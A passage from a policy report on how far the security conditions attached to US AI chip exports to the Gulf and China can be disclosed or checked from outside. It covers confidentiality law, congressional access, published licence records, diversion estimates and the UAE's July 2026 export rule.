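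The exception covers information that anyone submits or BIS obtains in connection with an application, a reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the law. The clause gives five examples:

- "the license application, license, or other authorization itself"
- requests for a classification or an advisory opinion, and the replies
- licence decisions, "and information pertaining thereto"
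- information or evidence from investigations
- information that someone obtained or supplied "in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation"

This confidentiality covers almost everything an outsider would need to test a security term. The conditions are part of the licence, an operator's quarterly report on where its chips are falls under the reporting requirement, and the findings of a BIS inspection count as enforcement. A private BIS warning to a data centre about a breach would also be confidential.

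The clause protects records of any "other authorization" as well as licences, so it covers the UAE's exports under either account of the country's new export status. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the status gave G42 "license-free access to advanced AI chips". Morgan Lewis, as noted earlier, says that each company still needs its own approval. The records stay confidential in both cases.

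The last example in the list is the hardest to interpret. It may protect only what governments tell each other under an agreement, such as a Qatari report on who rents the chips, or it may also protect the agreement's security terms, since one government supplied them to the other. The narrower reading seems more natural, partly because the broader one would conflict with the separate duty to publish international agreements. But a cautious official could rely on the broader reading to refuse a request.

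The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the Export Control Reform Act cites this exemption by section number. When an agency relies on Exemption 3, a court asks whether the record falls in the protected category, not whether releasing it would cause harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security would not have to show, for example, that publishing a rule about visitor logs would make a break-in easier. A journalist who requests the G42 licences under FOIA can therefore expect a refusal, and probably wouldn't get much further by suing.

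The Secretary's power to release information in the national interest is much more promising. The clause sets no test or procedure for using it, and the President can probably direct the Secretary to use it. Under the Export Administration Act, which ECRA replaced, a similar clause let the Secretary release information if withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the President could direct the Secretary to make that finding, and that a president had already done so. The opinion concerns the older law, but ECRA gives the decision to the same official in similar terms. An administration that wanted to publish the Gulf conditions would not need new legislation.

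The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already published licensing data on its own initiative. In July 2024, its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* gave totals for licence applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, the trade blacklist. BIS and other agencies reviewed 3,934 applications from 2018 to 2023. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. BIS cited "Congressional and public interest" and said it was keeping to ECRA's confidentiality requirements. Such totals show how often BIS approves sales but don't reveal the terms of those approvals.

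The clause also restricts only the government. Its wording does not stop a company from publishing its own licence, though a licence condition or a contract might.

### Who in Congress can see licence records

Congress has much better access than the public. The clause states that it does not authorise withholding information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

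| Who | Access under ECRA | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, researchers and other members of the public | None to protected information, unless the Secretary releases it | None on what the Secretary has released |
| Chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction | Can require BIS to give the committee any information it obtained under the export rules | The full committee must first find that withholding confidential information is "contrary to the national interest" |
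| Other members of Congress | No individual right to demand records | Committee members face the same limit as the chair |
| GAO | Access within the limits of its general law on agency records | May give confidential information only to Congress |

The ranking minority member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee. Investigative powers such as the subpoena mostly belong to the majority, so ECRA gives the minority an unusually strong right to information. But the majority can normally outvote the minority when the full committee decides whether to publish. A ranking member who read Humain's licence conditions and concluded that they were useless could therefore be barred from disclosing them to show the public why.

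ECRA does not list the committees that have "appropriate jurisdiction", but it requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the export regulations. Leaders of both committees have demanded records under the clause.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee first published some of this data in 2021, after its top Republican, Michael McCaul, asked for unanimous consent to release aggregate figures on sales to blacklisted companies. According to the committee's transcript, his request excluded applicants' names, brand names, item descriptions and licence numbers. The committee agreed, and Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reported the figures: 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers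 to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* (2021). BIS gave more specific objections after McCaul, by then chairman, obtained figures for early 2022. Its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) points out that licences usually last four years, that exporters estimate quantities in advance, and that they leave a substantial number of licences partly unused. It adds that aggregate data does not reflect "restrictive conditions" on approved licences.

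These warnings about the totals are fair. The last one is also a reason to publish more. If readers misjudge approvals because they can't see the conditions, BIS could correct that by releasing the conditions.

### Senator Warren's demand of July 2026

Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, used the clause in a letter dated 17 July 2026 to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She quoted ECRA's requirement to provide "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations and gave BIS until 7 August. The committee's minority announced the letter on 23 July in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

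The dispute was over the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to the letter, Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The rule therefore required foundries to presume that advanced chips need an export licence unless the foundries carry out certain checks.

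Warren argued that the foundry rule had no licence requirement of its own and relied on the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it accidentally left the foundry rule without a licence requirement. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to close a related gap in exports of AI chips, but the guidance did not mention foundries.

She made six requests, all for the period after BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, except the last:

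- any letter, advisory opinion or other message telling a company whether it needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to businesses based in China, Hong Kong, Macau or other embargoed places, or to their foreign subsidiaries
- similar messages to foundries and chip-packaging companies about the foundry rule
- all licence information under that rule, including applications, decisions, supporting documents and BIS's conditions for approval
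- any message to a company on whether the foundry rule's licence requirements still applied
- the foundries' quarterly reports and their KYC forms on chip designers
- every draft of a BIS question-and-answer document whose file name had referred to the foundry rule until BIS changed it, along with any assessment of how non-enforcement had affected that rule

The request for licence conditions matters most for security terms. It covers the detail that the 2021 and 2023 disclosures left out, though only for foundry exports. A letter with the same wording could be used to request the conditions on chips for G42, Humain or QAI.

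The requests also raise the question of which records the clause covers. Foundry reports and KYC forms are plainly information that BIS "obtained" under its regulations. BIS could argue that it did not obtain the draft questions and answers from anyone, because it wrote them itself. It could argue the same about licence conditions, but that argument would be weaker. The clause lists the licence itself among the records it protects from the public, which would make little sense if BIS did not hold the licence as information obtained under the law. Warren would have no quick remedy if BIS refused, because the clause sets no deadline and no penalty for ignoring a request.

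Her 29 July letter about the UAE's status did not cite the disclosure clause. She mostly asked about the bureau's staffing and delays, which are even further from the information that BIS collects from exporters. She also asked for the 2024 edition of the annual report to Congress that ECRA requires. According to her letter, licence applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

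Earlier, on 22 December 2025, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked the same power in a demand about Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). Reuters reported that they asked for every application to sell the chips to Chinese companies, and for each approval within 48 hours. By July 2026, Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to testimony by Kessler reported in The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

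### The China licence records of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of AI chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had requested 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act.

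The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presents the release as the chairman's own act, but the clause requires the full committee to approve publication. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that committee members voted for publication that day, which would satisfy this requirement.

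These were ordinary licences for sales to Chinese companies. They were not part of a government-backed agreement, and the Chinese government had not promised the United States any security measures in return. The release matters for the Gulf because the same confidentiality clause covers the Gulf licences, and a committee could publish those in the same way.

Unlike the 2021 figures, the 2026 records named companies. EconoTimes listed these approvals:

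| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so about 308,000 of the approved total was for other buyers. Seven of the nine figures are exactly 75,000, which may reflect a limit on what each supplier could sell to one buyer, in effect a licence condition. Nvidia said the approvals came with "limited volumes", but the limit per buyer is a guess from the numbers.

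The records let outsiders check the government's judgement against other evidence. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected were smuggling fronts. According to Inquisitr, The New York Times had reported that the firms had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Neither firm answered CNBC's request for comment, and Mast was unsure whether BIS had approved sales to them. The names gave reporters and legislators specific firms to investigate, though they didn't prove any diversion.

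The committee also noted that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so approvals that look reckless in November may have looked more ordinary in spring.

Reports of the records describe buyers, quantities, chip types, risk ratings and status, but no security conditions on any licence. Nvidia said the approvals were "subject to strict conditions" without listing them. The January 2026 rule gives the general requirements, but it would not include any stricter conditions that BIS wrote into a particular licence.

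Nor did the release show how many chips China received. The tables are dated 11 May 2026, so their "Approved, not shipped" label was already six months old when the committee published them. Other evidence suggests that some chips arrived later:

- Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few".
- Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story, AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).
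- Nvidia said in November that sales of the H200 and related chips in China had brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s there.

Chris McGuire, a specialist and former US official, seems to have confused the chips that Chinese companies were allowed to buy with the chips they received. He told reporters that more than 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD total 272,000 chips, which is 31 per cent of all the chips BIS approved.

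Commerce defended the process without disputing the figures, saying its January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies take part in the decisions. AMD said it complies with US export laws. Meeks, whose demand had covered the same sales, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". But Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving roughly one in four showed BIS was not simply agreeing to everything.

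Both judged how strict the process was mainly by who got approval and for how many chips. A licence for 75,000 chips with monthly inspections and a ban on military work is much stricter than one for the same number with neither condition, but the two would look the same in a table of approvals.

Arms exports fall under a separate law that provides for congressional review, and in January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would create a similar review for AI chip sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

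### The Case-Zablocki Act and agreements between governments

The United States makes most of its international agreements without a Senate vote. The Case-Zablocki Act (1 U.S.C. § 112b) is meant to ensure that Congress learns of them. Congress passed it in 1972, after senators learned that the executive branch had made secret commitments to other governments. The original Act gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement took effect to send Congress the text. It applied only to binding agreements, so an administration could avoid it by calling a deal a memorandum of understanding and making clear that neither side was legally bound.

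Congress rewrote the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now send the texts of agreements to congressional leaders, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee at least once a month. It must also explain the legal authority for each one. Other agencies have 15 days to give the State Department any agreement they conclude, so a deal that Commerce negotiates is covered too.

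The State Department must post the text of a binding agreement on its website within 120 days after the agreement enters into force.

The amended Act also covers "qualifying non-binding instruments", which the State Department must publish in batches at least every 120 days. A non-binding text qualifies if it is likely to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has asked about it in writing. Texts made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies do not qualify.

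A written request therefore has more effect under the Act than under ECRA. A ranking member who writes to the State Department about a non-binding chip agreement can bring it within the Act's publication rules, unless an exception applies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee can get both the licence records and the agreement for a deal. In the Senate, licence records go to the Banking Committee and agreements go to the Foreign Relations Committee, so neither automatically gets both.

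Two exceptions to publication matter particularly for security terms. The State Department does not have to publish classified texts, though it must still send them to Congress. It may also leave out annexes and similar documents that mainly settle technical details of a project under an agreement it has already published. Officials could publish Qatar's main promises and use this second exception to withhold a data centre's floor plan. They could also stretch it by treating an important threshold, such as how many chips a Chinese customer may rent, as a technical detail. The chair or ranking member of either committee can ask for an implementing document that the State Department has not submitted, and the department then has 30 days to provide it.

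Compliance with the old version of the Act was poor. The law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith sued under FOIA to obtain thousands of the memoranda that the State Department had sent to Congress with its agreements. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they reported that reporting and publication were both incomplete, and that the memoranda often did not identify a convincing legal basis for the agreements. Congress adopted several of their proposals in the 2022 reform.

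The study describes the system that the reform replaced, so it cannot show how well agencies meet the new deadlines. It does give a reason for caution when a text is missing, because under the old law an agreement's absence from the public collection was weak evidence that no agreement existed.

### Where the Gulf texts fit

The announcements of the UAE, Saudi and Qatari deals do not show which texts the Act covers or whether the State Department has reported or published any of the texts under the Act.

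The Qatar deal seems the most likely to produce a reportable document, since Commerce presents it as a deal with the Qatari government. A promise to authorise 300,000 advanced chips would probably have a significant effect on foreign policy, so the text should be reportable even if it is not binding. The monthly report to Congress would come before publication. If a binding agreement took effect on the day of the announcement, 23 November 2026, the State Department would have until 23 March 2027 to publish it, so the lack of a public text in early December does not breach the Act.

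The same calculation puts the deadline for the US–UAE partnership of May 2025 in September 2025. That deadline applied only if the two governments had a finished text to publish. They may instead have announced a general framework and left the details to a working group, which was still discussing security in March 2026. Each later document would have its own deadline.

The Saudi case could fall outside the Act. Commerce's November 2025 statement mentions talks with the companies about the requirements. If the security terms are only in licences, there is no agreement to report, and ECRA keeps the terms confidential. The broader US–Saudi partnership may have its own text, but publishing it would not necessarily reveal the conditions on Humain's chips.

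## What outsiders can find out without the text

Researchers and journalists have learned a good deal about AI chips abroad without seeing a licence or an agreement. They use satellite images, power permits, customs records, company accounts, indictments and interviews. Each source measures something different, and the errors are often large.

### Satellite images and power connections

A big AI data centre is hard to hide because its chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group measures sites from above. Its analysts look for cooling equipment around the buildings or on the roofs, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives them the site's IT power, the electricity its computers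 can draw. They then divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, to estimate the number of chips.

The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, on one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. They used this to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

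Most outside estimates of a data centre's power capacity are rough. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW. Its analysts once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, so estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work there. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

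Power records help reduce the error. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI had six sources on total power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. In other countries such permits may not be online, so outsiders would probably have to judge a Gulf site mainly from images.

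Coverage is also patchy. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the 96 sites in the database are in the United States. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) used imagery of the Gulf to report in July that the Stargate UAE campus seemed to be going ahead despite the war with Iran.

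### Qatar's chip ceiling in megawatts

Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to convert a chip ceiling into electrical power. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) gives roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Just Security equates 35,000 Blackwell chips with a 100 MW data centre, which works out at about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. The table applies both ratios to the Qatar deal.

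| Share of the deal | Chips | Power at 500,000 chips per gigawatt | Power at 35,000 chips per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAI | 100,000 | 200 MW | 286 MW |
| American operators | 200,000 | 400 MW | 571 MW |
| Total | 300,000 | 600 MW | 857 MW |

The two ratios may use different measures of power. A site's total power is 20 to 50 per cent higher than its IT power, mostly because of cooling, and 857 MW is about 43 per cent higher than 600 MW. Neither source specifies whether its figure is for total or IT power.

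If analysts measured 900 MW of IT power at the deal's sites in 2028, those sites would have room for 450,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, well over the ceiling. But given Epoch AI's error, the true figure could easily be as low as 640 MW, enough for only about 225,000 chips at 2.9 kilowatts each. The measurement would have to reach about 1,200 MW before the low end of the range exceeded the ceiling at both ratios. Even then, it would show only how many chips the buildings could hold. Some halls might be empty, some chips might have come from outside the deal, and later chip models may need more power each.

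A low measurement could prove more. If the sites measured 200 MW, the true figure would probably be no more than 280 MW, enough for about 140,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. If customs records or a company statement showed that all 300,000 chips had arrived, more than half would have to be in storage or elsewhere. That would be a good reason to investigate diversion, though it wouldn't show where the chips had gone.

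None of this reveals who uses the chips, because a chip gives off much the same heat whether its customer is a Qatari hospital or a Chinese company. Users are hard to identify even at well-studied American sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 237 MW of IT power and identifies Google as the owner of the chips, but it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The cloud contracts that would show who uses the chips are often secret. To check the separate limits for QAI and the American operators, an outsider would also need to know which company runs each building.

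### Customs records, company filings and court cases

Customs records can show chip shipments. An import record may name the buyer, the seller, the goods and their value, and commercial platforms sell such records for some countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, over about six months.

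C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The $13.4 million is about half a per cent of the sum in a single American criminal case, described below. Customs records are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many chips moved, though they are good for proving that particular chips did.

Company accounts cover almost every sale but don't show where any particular chip is. Nvidia reports its revenue from data centre products each quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits this revenue by chip model, mostly using the company's comments on its earnings, then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia shipped. Company registers are more useful for a single deal because they can show who owns a data centre's operator.

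Court cases rest on evidence that private researchers can't get, such as subpoenaed emails and invoices. The current administration has charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over alleged chip smuggling, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of the hardware reached China, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did.

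However, these cases become public late. Epoch AI notes that the public indictment came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company. Investigators may also be unable to trace where the hardware went. When Singapore opened a fraud case over servers in 2025, its minister K. Shanmugam said officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025). He had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

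### Estimates of total diversion

Epoch AI combined much of this evidence in April 2026 to estimate how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate uses two methods. The first starts from known cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It thought that reporters and authorities had probably detected about a quarter of diversion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese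 grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and gave about 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part, because nobody has measured it for chips and the researchers based their central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two companies also account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100 equivalents in the known cases, Supermicro with about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, with about 111,000. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the first method would give a much lower figure.

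Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, the agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would give.

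All these figures cover only chips that physically entered China. They exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent, so even a perfect estimate of diversion would not measure remote access.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed has had more outside scrutiny than almost any other buyer of AI chips. It was not part of a government-backed agreement, but its case shows how much investigators can learn from public records. The company began in 2023, when a Chinese gaming firm split off its overseas business.

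The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) drew on shipping records, company registers, site visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews. Its reporters found over 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion, of restricted Nvidia technology to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between June 2024 and June 2025. They learned that a BIS official had visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and that Nvidia hardware there was still in boxes. American officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

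Bloomberg then compared Megaspeed's chip imports with its installed chips. In passages quoted by Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The gap is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Nvidia replied that it had accounted for all the chips on site, and Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

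Ownership mattered because the purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed were still a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The Times followed the corporate records to a shell company registered at an accounting firm, where staff did not know how to reach its owner. C4ADS examined the ownership again in September 2026 and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Company registers help only when they name the real owners, and neither investigation could establish who Megaspeed's were.

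The Times noticed from trade records that Megaspeed's shipments had stopped by late July 2025, and Nvidia confirmed that new orders had ceased but did not explain why. The reason became public on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in a joint statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS agents and Singaporean police had carried out an inspection that same month.

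The Commerce and Justice departments released their joint statement after a dispute in the press. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed in August 2025 and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the contact. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told the agents to follow the rules strictly. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. In the joint statement, the departments do not mention the emails and say only that Justice took the lead after the inspection. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against it or Nvidia as of 11 November.

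The Times learned something about remote access from a human resources manager, who told a reporter that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had travelled to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and the Malaysian government began checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). Journalists learn of such cases when somebody tells them, so a data centre that hasn't been in the press may still have Chinese customers.

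### Chip location verification

A chip could also help show where it is. In the most widely discussed method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip to a landmark in Doha takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Doha and so can't be in China.

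The reply identifies the chip, and its timing shows roughly where the chip is. The reply doesn't reveal an exact address, the data on the chip, or who is renting it. The method therefore addresses diversion but not remote access.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, judged that the method was feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would produce useful leads for physical inspections to follow up. It also warned of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the cost below $1 million to set up and run the method for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each.

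Who would receive the results depends on the design:

- Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is for the data centre's operator, who chooses whether to install it. Nvidia has confirmed that it can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).
- Under the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, companies would verify locations and report to the government when they had evidence of diversion, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill.
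- CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, with a single body responsible for reporting chips that are out of place.

None of these designs would send reports to the public. Reports that reached the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably be confidential under the Export Control Reform Act, so an outsider might learn of a missing chip only through a prosecution or an official release of the records.

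The bill does not necessarily require pings. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that control the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose a mechanism. She objects that the audits need only be "periodic" and that the bill does not require surprise visits.

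The industry has resisted the tracking rules, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could do what the bill asks, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, including new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on the defence bill.

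### Terms that outsiders can and cannot check

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where chips are, who has access to them and what they are used for. Outside evidence is much better for location than for access or use. The table applies this to the subjects a chip agreement is likely to cover.

| Subject of the term | Best outside evidence | What usually stays unknown |
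|---|---|---|
| Site | Satellite images, permits | Who enters the building and what happens inside |
| Scale | Cooling equipment, power records, customs data | The exact number and model of chips |
| Ownership | Company registers, contracts | Owners behind shell companies |
| Diversion | A gap between imports and capacity; indictments | Where missing chips went |
| Remote access | Interviews and leaks | Who is using the chips |
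| KYC | An exposed front company | Whether the operator made the required checks |
| Model weights | A stolen copy that surfaces | How well the site protects them |

Outsiders can gather and publish facts about a data centre's site, scale and ownership without seeing the agreement. They would need the text to call something a breach, but a data centre twice the expected size would raise questions anyway. Remote access, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and the protection of model weights leave almost no evidence outside the building. Disclosure matters most for these three, because without the terms and some account of the operator's compliance, the public must rely mostly on chance leaks.

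Overhead images of G42's buildings in the UAE cannot show whether the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres there survived the July 2026 change in the country's export status. Just Security argued that the change removed the limits, because they were in export licences that no longer applied. Morgan Lewis read the change more narrowly, and on that reading some limits may have survived.

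## What follows when only a summary is published

When a government publishes only a summary, outsiders have to guess how strict the security terms are, whether officials have changed them and whether anybody has broken them. Other buyers don't know what they would have to promise. Defenders of a deal can't disprove its critics' worst suspicions.

The UAE is the best case for testing these effects. Commerce never published the conditions on the chips it approved for G42 in November 2025, but it published the July 2026 rule that changed how G42 gets its chips.

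### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that help decide which exports need a licence. The UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, until *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 10 July. The rule removed the UAE from both groups and added it to group A:5, whose members include Britain and Australia.

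The move did not free AI chips for the whole country. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, but waived it where the recipient and every end user are on a new approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

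A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS published no standard that a chip buyer has to meet. The list is public, but ECRA keeps requests for advisory opinions and the replies confidential, so outsiders can see which companies were approved but not why.

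BIS added that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement is not in the binding part of the rule, so exports involving MGX still need a licence unless another approval covers them.

The government's reasons are mostly about the alliance. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support in the war against Iran, and its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. In the rule, BIS also cites the UAE's own export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and notes that it keeps an export control officer in the country. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the UAE's ambassador welcomed the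 decision as the product of decades of dependable cooperation.

BIS does not set out any new security duty that the UAE accepted in return. The "commitment" on diversion is one more summary.

### What approved companies still have to do

G42 no longer needs a licence for its chips, so BIS has no new licence to attach conditions to. Every end user must still be on the approved list, so G42 cannot hand chips to an unlisted company. BIS also warns that being listed does not override its separate rules on prohibited uses and users. According to Morgan Lewis, the general ban on dealing in goods while knowing of a violation still applies, and "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

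The rule has no provisions on remote access, reporting, physical security or model weights for the companies on the list. The end-user requirement would cover remote access only if a company that rents time on a chip counts as the chip's end user. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. On that view, a Chinese cloud customer of G42 probably isn't an end user, so the requirement would not keep it out.

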